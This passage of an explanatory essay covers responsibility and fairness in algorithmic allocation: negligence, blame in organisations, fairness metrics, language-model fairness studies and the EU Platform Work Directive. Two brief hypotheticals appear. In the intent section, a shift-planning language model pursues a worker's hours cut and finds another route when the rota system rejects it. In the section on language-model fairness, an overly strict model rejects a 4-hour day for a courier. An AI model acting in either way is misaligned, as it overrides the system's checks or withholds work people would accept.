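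The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further a purpose through their involvement. If so, Quinn calls it direct agency, even when the harm itself is of no use to the agent. He includes cases in which the agent removes an obstacle that the victim presents, a description that fits a person treated as an inefficiency fairly well. On this view, direct agency isn't always wrong, but justifying a harm done this way takes a larger benefit than justifying the same harm done as a side effect.

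Even so, a loss can be the means to a saving without being a wrong. A lot depends on whether the person had a claim to what they lost. A shopper who switches to a cheaper baker saves money by not paying the old one, but the old baker has no grievance because he had no claim to the shopper's money. A courier who has given up other work to be available has some claim, and the Arkansas recipients had a much stronger one, because they had been relying on a public programme for help that they could not easily get elsewhere.

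People's judgements about what someone intended can also depend on whether the result was good or bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) described a company chairman who starts a programme after hearing that it will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants the profit. Of the people who heard this version, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who heard instead that the programme would help the environment, and that the chairman cared just as little, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. If people call a side effect intentional because they disapprove of it, a company's critics and defenders may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the company intended the harm.

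### Accidents and the duty to look

The third premise, that harm which is neither an end nor a means is at worst an accident, appears to rest on the doctrine of double effect but misapplies it. Under that doctrine, a lack of intent is never enough to justify harm. A doctor may risk a dying patient's life to relieve severe pain, but may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and excuse the death as a side effect. Michael Walzer, who applied the doctrine to war, argued that people who foresee harm to others must also accept some burden themselves to reduce it. A courier firm that would not spend 6 pounds a day to keep C in work would have trouble meeting that condition.

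The premise also leaves no room for negligence. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company whose software minimises the cost of cloth and recommends a new factory, where conditions turn out to be dangerous. Leaving those conditions out of the model was careless if the designer didn't know about them and deliberate if the designer did. The model is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell which it was from the objective and constraints.

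The answer has to come from other evidence, such as emails, test results, complaints and their dates. Patients warned the British health service about the five-year cap on the liver score in 2015, so from then on the people responsible could not say that nobody had raised the possibility. Some of Amazon's own teams linked the pace of work to injuries, although another team disagreed. Such evidence shows that someone knew of a risk, but not that they wanted the harm, and Laufer and colleagues go too far in calling a knowing omission "malicious". A buyer who knows that the factory is dangerous and wants only cheap cloth is still to blame, but for indifference to the workers rather than malice.

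Ignorance is sometimes deliberate. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe it to be false. A buyer who strongly suspects that a factory is dangerous can't plead ignorance by cancelling the inspection. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a study of blame in large organisations, applies a similar rule to executives. Ignorance excuses them only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. They are responsible if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, even if they did not foresee which employee would make which mistake. Thompson's example is that strong incentives to finish fast make people more likely to compromise safety. Likewise, a platform that halves a rider's fee for being a minute late should expect some riders to jump red lights.

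How hard does an organisation have to look? In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule for negligence, under which someone must take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss that it would prevent and L the size of that loss. In the home-care example, cuts take effect for 423 people. If an agency phoned each of them a week later at 20 dollars a call, it would spend 8,460 dollars. If the calls prevented a quarter of the 21 extra injuries, the agency ought to make them as long as an injury costs more than about 1,600 dollars, as almost any serious one does.

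Hand's rule is a useful minimum, but it too minimises costs, so a large enough saving would justify leaving a few people in great danger. Judging designers after an accident can also be unfair to them, because almost any warning then looks obvious. A fair judge would ask what the designers could have found out at the time, and how much money and effort that would have taken.

Even if a harm really was an accident, step 4 doesn't follow, at least if it means that those who suffered have no claim on anyone. The law sometimes makes people pay for damage they neither intended nor could control, for instance when their property accidentally damages someone else's. Some critics of double effect, including the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, object to the inference on different grounds. They think an agent's intentions reveal what was good or bad about the agent's reasoning, but don't settle whether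 the act was permissible. If they are right, good intentions cannot make an allocation permissible. Neither the defenders nor the critics of double effect therefore support the excusing argument.

A better argument is that harm which is neither an end nor a means is permissible if the benefit is large enough and the people in charge took reasonable care to discover and reduce the harm. The rehabilitation programme could honestly make this argument to P, but it would need evidence of what it had checked and which alternatives it had considered. Saying "we meant no harm" is appealing because it seems to make such evidence unnecessary.

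### When many people contribute

The argument so far assumes there is somebody to judge, but in large organisations so many people contribute to a decision that it may be hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Bad excuses are part of the difficulty. Suppose the courier firm's rules require two of its three directors to approve a plan that has no rests, and all three sign. Each can truthfully say that the plan would have gone ahead without their signature. As Thompson notes about such excuses, if one works for one person it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible. The usual remedy is a looser test of causation, the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Any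 two signatures are sufficient together, and each is necessary to its pair, so all three directors are causes.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers conclude too quickly that responsibility disappears in groups. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person chose freely, contributed causally in the NESS sense and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. On this account all three directors are responsible, which resolves the puzzle.

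But the analysis assumes that everyone knows which combinations of actions lead to which outcomes. People in allocation systems often don't, and the analyst and the manager at the courier firm didn't. In later work, Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmentation seems the better description here. The manager is responsible for the objective, the analyst for the data and the owner for the budget, but nobody is responsible for C having no work.

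Thompson accepts that even after everyone has received their share of blame, the total may look small beside the damage. He proposes appointing people in advance to watch for faults in the organisation's structure and to make or recommend changes, so that they are to blame if they don't. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people usually get inside knowledge by working closely with those they are supposed to watch.

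### Structural injustice and structural violence

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for culprits, however carefully, can miss the main problem. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she says that structural injustice exists when many people's actions combine to put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or abundance. Most of the people who contribute to it are following accepted rules and pursuing ordinary goals.

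Young's example is the clothing trade. At the time, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, through layers of importers, exporters and contractors. The factory owners at the bottom were often close to insolvency and could say with some truth that they couldn't afford shorter hours or better ventilation. Young proposes that everyone who contributes to such a process, including shoppers, shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame for it. This responsibility mainly concerns the future. Ordinary blame still applies, and she says that managers who put productivity above workers' health remain liable for the harm.

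Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, reply that ordinary liability reaches further than Young allows. If a buyer's demand for ever faster and cheaper deliveries helps to keep a factory dangerous, both the buyer and the factory owner have contributed, and blaming one doesn't absolve the other. They also argue that purely forward-looking responsibility is too lenient. A company that ignored the problem for twenty years would then owe no more than one that had tried to solve it, so it would have little reason to act now.

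This criticism is convincing for most allocation systems. Identifiable officials set the ceiling on hours in Arkansas's home-care programme, whereas a garment market has no objective function that anybody could rewrite. Young's account fits better where competition limits what each organisation can do. If one delivery platform relaxes its time limits and its rival doesn't, customers may move to the rival, whose riders will keep rushing. Blaming the first platform for its earlier limits would not change the rival's. Changing both takes regulators, customers and riders as well as the companies, which is roughly what Young had in mind.

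The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung had used a stronger word, "violence". In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), he argued that violence is present whenever something avoidable keeps people's physical and mental achievements below what they could be. A death from tuberculosis today is violence because medicine can prevent it, which nobody could do in the eighteenth century. When no identifiable person does the harm, Galtung calls the violence structural. By this definition, a bed sore that results from a cut in care is violence, even if every official acted in good faith.

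The idea usefully starts from the injury instead of from the search for someone who meant it. But the economist Kenneth Boulding objected, in *Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung* (1977), that poverty and violence have different causes and need different remedies, and that using one word for both hides this. The definition also gives odd results under real scarcity. If two patients need the same liver, either death can be avoided, but not both. It would be strange to call the surgeon's choice violent whichever patient she saves. Galtung's term describes what happens to people regardless of whether anyone had a better option.

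### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to trace, it may fall on whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

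One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information that resulted from the plant's design.

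Some people who work with allocation systems are in a similar position. A clinician who signs a refusal recommended by software may have only minutes to read the file, and a manager at a delivery station has to enforce a time limit someone else set. If a patient or a rider gets hurt, the clinician or manager is the obvious person to accuse.

However, Elish's concept works better as a warning than as a test. It applies only when blame falls on someone who had little control, so an investigator must establish how much control the person had before calling them a crumple zone. Elish opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Federal investigators later concluded that the driver had been distracted by her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety practices. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may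 have taken more than her share of the blame, but she was partly responsible.

People can also shift blame onto the system. When the assessors in Arkansas blamed the computer, they protected themselves, and they protected the officials who had chosen the algorithm even more, because an algorithm has no motives to question.

### Whether software can intend harm

In the Model Penal Code's sense, purpose requires a conscious object, and a linear program isn't conscious of anything. It also fails a less demanding test. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about, tracks progress and tries again if the first attempt fails. A solver does something a little like this with the wage bill, since it finds the next cheapest plan if A falls ill. But it doesn't do this with C's loss of work. If a new contract made it cheapest to give C 8 hours,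 the solver would do so at once.

A language model that plans a firm's shifts is a less clear case. It might write that cutting C's hours would save money, try to make the cut, and look for another way to make it if the rota system rejects the change. On Bratman's account, this resembles intending the cut as a means, whether or not the model is conscious. The model might also mention C's rent in its reasoning, and the harm would then be foreseen in a sense that doesn't apply to a linear program.

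None of this would excuse the people in charge. An employer who hires a ruthless manager and never checks on them is at least negligent, and the same would hold for an employer who uses software that treats people the same way. If anything, an owner has more reason to check a system that can find, without being told, that dropping people saves money.

Intent can matter to C even though the lost wages are the same either way, because people care about more than the size of their loss. The philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much by accident as on purpose, but you will resent it only if the person acted from ill will or contempt. He included contemptuous disregard for your existence, which is close to what people describe when they find that a formula left them out. If the software has no attitudes,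 C has no reason to resent it, but C may have good reason to resent an owner who knew what the software was doing and welcomed the saving.

Intention also affects what C should expect next. A manager who wants C gone will find another method, so correcting the software won't help C much. If nobody is hostile to C, correcting the objective could end the harm completely. But a hostile manager can persecute only so many people at a time and will eventually leave, whereas an objective function that gives no weight to C affects everyone in C's position, at every depot that uses it, until somebody changes it.

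## Giving people's interests weight in the model

A modeller can include C's interest in having work either as a constraint on the courier firm's model or as a weighted term in its objective function, which trades that interest off against savings. With a constraint, C tends to get only the minimum it requires, while with a weight, a large enough saving can outweigh any amount of harm to C.

### A floor for C's hours

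Suppose the firm must give every courier at least 4 hours a day. The cheapest plan then gives A 8 hours and B and C 4 each, which delivers exactly 160 parcels. It costs 240 pounds, against 216 for the original plan. The price of fairness is the extra 24 pounds as a percentage of the lowest possible bill, which is 11 per cent.

C earns 60 pounds a day from the floor. The firm pays 24 of that, and B, whose day shrinks from 6.4 hours to 4, loses the other 36. The rule that protects C therefore also sets B's hours. Laufer and colleagues describe a property developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats and, to maximise profit, builds only the required number. They also compare two ways for a city to provide transport. A private company maximises profit and serves poor neighbourhoods only as far as its contract requires, whereas a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Both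 models include access and money, but only the agency has a reason to add another bus once it has met the minimum.

Constraints still have advantages. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, recommend working more like the law, which mostly prohibits things and reacts to problems as they arise. They argue that where people disagree, facts are uncertain or somebody is gaming the system, setting boundaries can be more robust than optimising, unless too many people push at the boundaries. C can also check a 4-hour floor without seeing the model.

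### A price for C's hours

The firm could instead credit itself with w pounds for every hour C works, to represent what the work is worth to C:

minimise 15a + 15b + 15c − wc

C's reduced cost in the original plan was 6 pounds an hour. If w is below 6, C still gets no hours. If w is above 6, C gets the full 8 hours, B drops to 1.6 hours and the wage bill rises to 264 pounds. No value of w makes 4 hours the single best answer, because the new term gives C's eighth hour the same weight as the first.

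A fixed weight also means that the firm will accept a harm once doing so saves enough money. Suppose the model gives each minute of courier A's half-hour rest a weight of 40 pence. On an ordinary day, cutting a minute saves 30 pence of B's wages, so A keeps the rest. On a busy day, B has no hours left and C carries the extra parcels, so cutting a minute saves 50 pence. The software then removes the whole rest when A probably needs it most. A firm can limit this by setting a minimum rest and giving a weight to each minute above it.

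Kloumann and Tygert doubt that any single total can properly represent people's interests, and they give an example from statistics. Someone estimating three or more unrelated averages can reduce the expected total of squared errors by letting each estimate depend on the data for the others, but an individual estimate may get worse. Similarly, a weighted objective for a workforce can rise while the result for any one person gets worse.

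### Max-min and alpha-fairness

Another approach is to change what the model maximises. The max-min rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. For the couriers, with hours as the measure of how well off they are, this means

maximise the smallest of a, b and c

subject to 12a + 10b + 6c = 160

The answer is the equal division mentioned earlier (about 5.7 hours each, for 257 pounds), and its price of fairness is 19 per cent. The model has to set the number of parcels equal to 160. If it allowed more, the rule would give everyone 8 hours, enough time to deliver 64 more parcels than were ordered.

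Fairness also gets more expensive as the floor rises. Up to 4 hours, each hour added to the floor costs the firm 6 pounds, because only C's hours have to rise. Above 4 hours, each added hour costs 10 pounds, because B's hours have to rise too, which takes hours from A, the fastest courier.

Between ignoring inequality and caring only about the worst-off there is a whole range of rules. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, analyse a standard family of them, known as alpha-fairness. (Bertsimas later led the team that planned Boston's school start times.) If person j ends up with utility u(j), the rule is to

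maximise the sum over everyone of u(j)^(1−α) / (1 − α)

The number α, which is zero or more, measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula adds up utilities. At α = 1 it adds up their logarithms, a rule called proportional fairness, under which the same small percentage gain counts equally for everyone. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches max-min. An extra point for a person who already has u points counts for u^(−α), so a point for somebody with 2 points counts four times as much as a point for somebody with 8 at α = 1, and sixteen times as much at α = 2.

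To see what this does, suppose that the rehabilitation programme can split its one place between P, who would gain 5 points from the whole of it, and Q, who would gain 8, and that each gains in proportion to their share:

| α | P's share of the place | P's benefit | Q's benefit | Total benefit | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 19% |
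| 2 | 56% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 21% |
| No limit (max-min) | 62% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 23% |

When the aim is a large total instead of a small bill, the price of fairness is

(largest possible total − total under the fair rule) / largest possible total

Most of the change in the table comes from giving inequality any serious weight. Unlike the fixed credit for C's hours, the formula never leaves P with nothing once α is above zero, because the value of P's first few minutes has no upper limit. But the formula still relies on the scores being right.

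### How much fairness can cost

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011 and proved how large it can get. With n people, the most that each rule can cost is

proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1) / n

max-min fairness: 1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

This comes to 9 and 11 per cent for two people, 44 and 64 per cent for nine, and 81 and 96 per cent for a hundred.

Both limits assume that everyone would reach the same utility if the system served them alone. P and Q don't meet this assumption because their maximums are 5 and 8, and the prices of fairness in their case, 19 and 23 per cent, are well above the limits for two people. The limits also assume that any mixture of two possible allocations is possible. That holds for hours of therapy but not for a single liver, unless one counts each patient's chances in a lottery. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024)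 gives exact limits for cases where the maximums differ. When the maximums are equal, the max-min limit is exact for any n, and the proportional limit is exact when n is a square number, according to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025).

In one example of such a large loss, five machines are free for an hour. Five customers each need a different machine, and four others each need all five machines at once. A customer gains 1 point for a full hour and proportionally less for a shorter time. The largest possible total is 5 points, from serving only the customers who need one machine. Under max-min, five customers share each machine and get 12 minutes each, so the nine customers gain 1.8 points in total, a loss of 64 per cent. The loss is this large because helping one of the four takes time from five other people at once.

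An alarming worst case is a poor reason for refusing to give people's interests weight, because few allocation systems resemble it and an organisation can calculate how much efficiency it would lose in its own case. The courier firm would find a loss of 11 per cent from a guaranteed minimum and 19 per cent from equality.

The worst cases are more useful for choosing α. Bertsimas and colleagues show that, as the number of people n grows, the guaranteed share of the largest possible total shrinks roughly like n^(−α/(α+1)). The smallest guaranteed utility, as a share of what max-min would guarantee, shrinks like n^(−1/α). Ignoring constant factors, raising α from 1 to 2 for a hundred people cuts the guaranteed total from 10 per cent of the largest possible to 5, but raises the guaranteed minimum from 1 per cent of the max-min level to 10.

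They suggest that managers set α once, as a long-term policy. Their case study is about reassigning landing and take-off slots in bad weather, where airlines with competing interests would be unlikely to accept a balance that changed with each day's data. They also remark that American practice at the time neglected efficiency, because it aimed to divide slots fairly between airlines and did not take delays into account.

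### What a wait for water costs

In disaster relief, both methods can fail when supplies run short. Many relief planning models come from commercial logistics, where a company meets every customer's demand at the lowest delivery cost. *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) explains why this approach fails after an earthquake or a flood. If the model requires a minimum level of service everywhere, there may be no plan that provides it, and modellers then alter the constraints until the computer returns a plan, which makes the result arbitrary. If the model instead charges a fixed penalty for each missed delivery and the penalty is low, the cheapest plan is to incur the penalty and skip the places that are expensive to reach.

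Some models minimise unmet demand and so ignore urgency. If two villages are short of the same amount of water, one that has had none for three days counts the same as one that ran out this morning. Unmet needs also don't add up from day to day, because a person who has gone three days without water can't drink three days' worth when the truck arrives.

In *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013) propose minimising social cost, which is the cost of logistics plus what they call deprivation cost. Deprivation cost is the economic value of the suffering people endure because they lack a good or service. It rises faster the longer they wait. The calculation includes people whom a delivery passes by, because they are still waiting.

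Suppose that one truck can take water to one of two villages at the end of each day. A trip to the near village costs 100 pounds and a trip to the far one 300. In either village, a wait of t days causes suffering that the model values at 100 × t² pounds, and a delivery starts the count again. The figures are invented. Over four days, three of the possible plans compare as follows, including any wait still unfinished at the end:

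| Destination each day | Transport | Suffering, near village | Suffering, far village | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, near, near, near | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Near, far, near, near | 600 | 600 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Near, far, near, far | 800 | 600 | 800 | 2,200 |

A planner who minimises the cost per delivery chooses the first plan and never visits the far village. The second plan has the lowest social cost of all possible schedules. This depends on the shape of the curve. If every day of waiting cost a flat 100 pounds, suffering would come to 800 pounds under any plan, and the truck would again go to the near village every day. The gaps between home-care visits in Arkansas had a similar structure.

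In *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*, Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues estimate the deprivation cost curve by inferring what people value from the choices they make, such as paying more to get water sooner. People with little money will pay less to end a wait, however thirsty they are, so prices taken from their choices could understate a poor village's suffering. A planner can avoid this by using one curve for everyone.

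The objection to pricing suffering at all is harder to answer, because once thirst has a price, a large enough saving on fuel can justify leaving people thirsty. But a planner who refuses to set a price still acts on one. A planner who chooses the first plan over the second saves 200 pounds on transport, and so values sparing the far village a four-day wait at less than 200 pounds. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras similarly argue that models that never put suffering and operating costs on a common scale rely on subjective parameters, so the plan reflects the modellers' own preferences. If the price is explicit, other people can at least dispute it.

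That is a good argument for stating the price, but the total is still not a safe guide on its own. If the far village had a tenth as many people, its suffering would count for a tenth as much, and the plan with the lowest social cost would leave it without water for all four days. An agency that finds this unacceptable also needs a maximum wait, at least when it has enough trucks and water to meet it.

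### Whether language models can do the weighing

All these methods require someone to list the interests in advance. A language model might mention A's rest or C's rent unprompted without giving either any weight, so researchers have to test how models actually divide things.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten small division problems from an earlier experiment with people. Each problem listed how much a few people valued several goods, and the model had to find the fairest allocation. Each model received each problem 100 times.

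One problem had three goods and 5 units of money to share out:

| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first good goes to person 1, the second to person 2 and the third to person 3, the three people have 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 makes all three equal at 45, and 55 per cent of the human participants proposed this. GPT-4o did so in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent, while Claude and Llama never did. Giving the money to person 3 can also be justified, because person 3 would rather have had the first good and would otherwise envy person 1. About 13 per cent of people chose this option. Gemini chose it in 4 per cent of its answers, and the other models never did.

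The models often allocated goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total value or an absence of envy, but seldom equality. They also made basic errors, such as comparing two values incorrectly. When the researchers offered a menu of four or five allocations instead, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still rarely chose it. GPT-4o and Claude usually chose an equal division when it was offered, so much of their difficulty lay in constructing one. A firm might do better to let a solver generate the options and use the language model only to compare them.

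These models are now old, and newer ones make fewer arithmetic mistakes. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. It used judgements by 150 people, each of whom had answered ten questions about sharing a treasure of ten items among four pirates. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions in the same order. In one question, the treasure is worth 236 dollars to the participant, who receives items worth 73 dollars, more than a quarter of the total, and has to say whether that share is acceptable. Other questions ask whether the participant would like to swap with another pirate.

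The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed 61 per cent of the time, less than the much smaller Phi-4-14B, which scored highest. Perfect agreement was impossible because people disagree with each other, but the models also differed from people in consistent ways. Most models were more likely than people to accept a share when nobody else's looked better, and less likely when the division was only approximately fair. Every model took more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, while people took fewer than half. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

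The wording of the question also affected which standard a model applied. The researchers examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own items and were asked whether their share was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it came to a quarter of the total. When they were asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already free of envy. A firm that asked a model whether C's rota was acceptable might therefore get a different standard of fairness from a firm that asked whether C should trade places with B, without either firm having deliberately chosen one.

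Han and colleagues argue that being too strict about fairness is no safer for a model than being too lax, because when goods can't be divided, an exactly fair allocation often doesn't exist. A strict model negotiating for C might reject a day of 4 hours because A has 8, leaving C with nothing, although C would gladly have taken the 4 hours. The test is limited because it put the models in the position of someone receiving a share rather than someone dividing the goods, and its definitions of fairness didn't account for need, which matters most in home care or medicine. Agreement with people also doesn't prove that a model weighs interests well, since the people may be wrong.

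### A simulated transplant committee

In the test closest to a real allocation, Hasjim, Azarfar and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) simulated the kind of hospital committee that decides whether a patient may join the liver transplant waiting list. Four copies of a language model played a liver specialist, a surgeon, a cardiologist and a social worker. They read summaries of patients' records and agreed on whether to recommend a transplant. *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care* (Kolbinger and Kather, 2026) reports that across 8,412 cases the simulated committee was 98.2 per cent accurate at spotting conditions that rule out a transplant, 94.9 per cent accurate at judging whether patients would benefit over six months, and 92.0 per cent accurate over one year.

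These figures are less impressive than they look. According to York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?*, the data came from adults who had already received a liver, and the researchers added simulated patients with conditions that should exclude them. Most recipients live for at least a year (in Britain about 85 per cent live for at least five), so a committee that recommended every recipient would also have been right most of the time. The test also measured survival after a transplant more than the benefit from it, because recipients' records can't show how long they would have lived without one. And the committee considered one patient at a time, so it never had to choose between two people who needed the same liver, as Britain's Transplant Benefit Score does.

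The study found that the committee recommended transplants somewhat less often for women, Hispanic and multiracial patients, people with bile duct diseases, people from well-off areas and those who had left education after grade school. Kolbinger and Kather describe the committee's decisions as fair overall. *When AI Decides Who Gets an Organ*, a 2026 position paper, draws a harsher conclusion from a similar simulation. It reports systematic disadvantages by sex, ethnicity and social position, and attributes them to the agents' use of non-clinical facts such as a patient's insurance, education and neighbourhood.

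This is the drawback of a system that can take account of things nobody listed. A linear program can lower a patient's priority because of their schooling only if somebody enters schooling as a number, which an auditor can find. A language model may do so because of a mention in a case summary. The same ability might let it factor in that a patient has waited three years and can do little but sleep, which the British score leaves out.

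*AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from UHN, the Toronto hospital network that led the study, reports that the team is now evaluating the tool at several centres internationally. So far, the errors have mostly been in patients with cancer or a complicated medical history, for whom a committee would most want a second opinion. The researchers present the system as support for human committees, which would keep final responsibility.

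None of these experiments measured how much weight a model gives one interest against another, but researchers could measure this with the method they use to put a price on waiting for water. They could offer a model pairs of courier plans that differ only in the length of A's rest and the money saved, and find how much money a plan must save before the model chooses to cut each minute of rest. If that amount rose steeply as the rest got shorter, the model would be protecting A in roughly the way a deprivation curve does. If the amount changed whenever someone reworded the question, the firm would not know how much weight A's rest had in its rota.

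## Duties to explain, review and correct decisions

An organisation can consider only the interests that someone in the process knows about. Suppose courier A uses the half-hour rest to phone a sick parent. The firm can't include that in its model until A tells someone, and A has no reason to mention it until the firm announces that software now sets the length of the rest. Writing and testing a new objective for the model also takes time, while a person with the right authority can cancel a harmful decision the same day.

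Nor does a better objective change who pays when a plan goes wrong. Removing A's rest saves the firm 9 pounds a day. Suppose it also creates a one-in-5,000 chance each day of a crash that costs A 60,000 pounds, which is an expected loss of 12 pounds a day. If the firm has to pay for such crashes, the loss moves into its own accounts, and the firm has a reason to restore the rest even if it cares only about money. In the notation of Learned Hand's test for negligence, a firm that counts only its own money takes a precaution when

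B < q × P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P × L the expected loss, and q the share of such losses that the firm ends up paying for. Here q has to be above 9/12, or 75 per cent. If injured couriers had to prove that somebody meant to hurt them, q would be close to zero. It would also be low if they couldn't find out that a change in the software had shortened their rest.

### Four duties

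Notice means telling people that a system ranks them or allocates something to them, and by what criteria, before it affects them. Explanation means giving someone the reasons for a particular decision. Human review means that a person reconsiders the decision and has the power to overturn it. Monitoring of outcomes means checking what later happened to the people the system affected, including those who never complained. Each duty catches different harms:

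| Duty | Administrative harm | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Lets people discover a low rank or a new rule | Lets people warn of a danger before the rule takes effect |
| Explanation | Exposes a wrong entry in someone's file | Catches little, because many injuries follow from no single decision |
| Human review | Reverses a refusal, a cut or a closed account | Prevents injury if it comes before the service stops |
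| Monitoring | Finds people who lose again and again | Finds injuries that build up over thousands of decisions |

Explanation and review work best when a decision contains an error. If worker C asks why they got no shifts, the firm can accurately reply that C costs 2.50 pounds a parcel and B costs 1.50. A reviewer who may only check the figures has to uphold the result. A reviewer with wider powers could give C an hour, but B would lose 36 minutes without having had a say. If the complaint is about the rule itself, the reviewer needs a way to pass it to whoever chose the objective.

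### People who never learn that they were ranked

Someone whose benefit stops gets a letter, or at least notices that the money has gone, but someone who is ranked low may see no such sign. C sees only an empty rota, and a patient on a waiting list isn't told when a liver goes to someone else. The 2025 review of Britain's liver scheme called for appeals against a patient's priority, but these help only patients who know they have a score.

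The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is

k × a × s

where k is the share of affected people who find out, a the share of those who appeal, and s the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a system wrongly gives 1,000 people a low rank, one in ten finds out, one in five of those appeals, and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 18 cases. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 20, while telling everybody about their rank would raise it to 180. (The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who find out by themselves are likely to be more determined than average.)

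A closed account is much harder for a worker to miss. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). These are workers' own reports from one state, but they suggest that review can correct many decisions when people know about them, and that the platforms often checked only after cutting off somebody's income.

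Monitoring can find mistakes without anyone complaining. If 5 per cent of low ranks are wrong and an auditor checks 100 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent. To find an interest that the scoring left out, though, the auditor has to talk to the people ranked as well as recalculate their scores.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes versions of all four duties. It applies to companies that use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to organise paid work through a website or app. It covers systems that take or support decisions "by electronic means", which includes linear programs as well as language models.

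A platform must tell workers what kinds of decision its systems make or support, which main parameters they use and how much each one matters. It must do this by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Workers can also demand an explanation of any decision the systems make or support. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

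A worker can ask for a review of a decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The platform must also employ people with the training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. A Gap store manager had no such protection when an email to the whole district showed the manager's overspending on hours in red. At least every two years, the platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how the system's decisions have affected people.

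These rights are strong as written, but they leave gaps. The Directive does not require a platform to keep an account open during a review. A courier who earns 120 pounds a day could lose 1,200 pounds while waiting ten working days for a reply. In Arkansas, by contrast, the state was supposed to continue people's home care while it considered a timely appeal. The duty to correct a decision also applies only if the decision infringed the worker's rights. C has no right to a shift, so a platform could explain the ranking and still give C no work.

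The European Union went further on physical harm. Platforms must assess the risk of accidents and strain from their systems, and may not use them in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. A time limit that keeps shrinking until riders jump red lights would be hard to defend under this rule. But the rule protects only workers who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. Self-employed riders have rights to notice and explanation, including reasons for a closed account, but this rule does not protect them from deadlines that make the work dangerous. The Directive presumes employment where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

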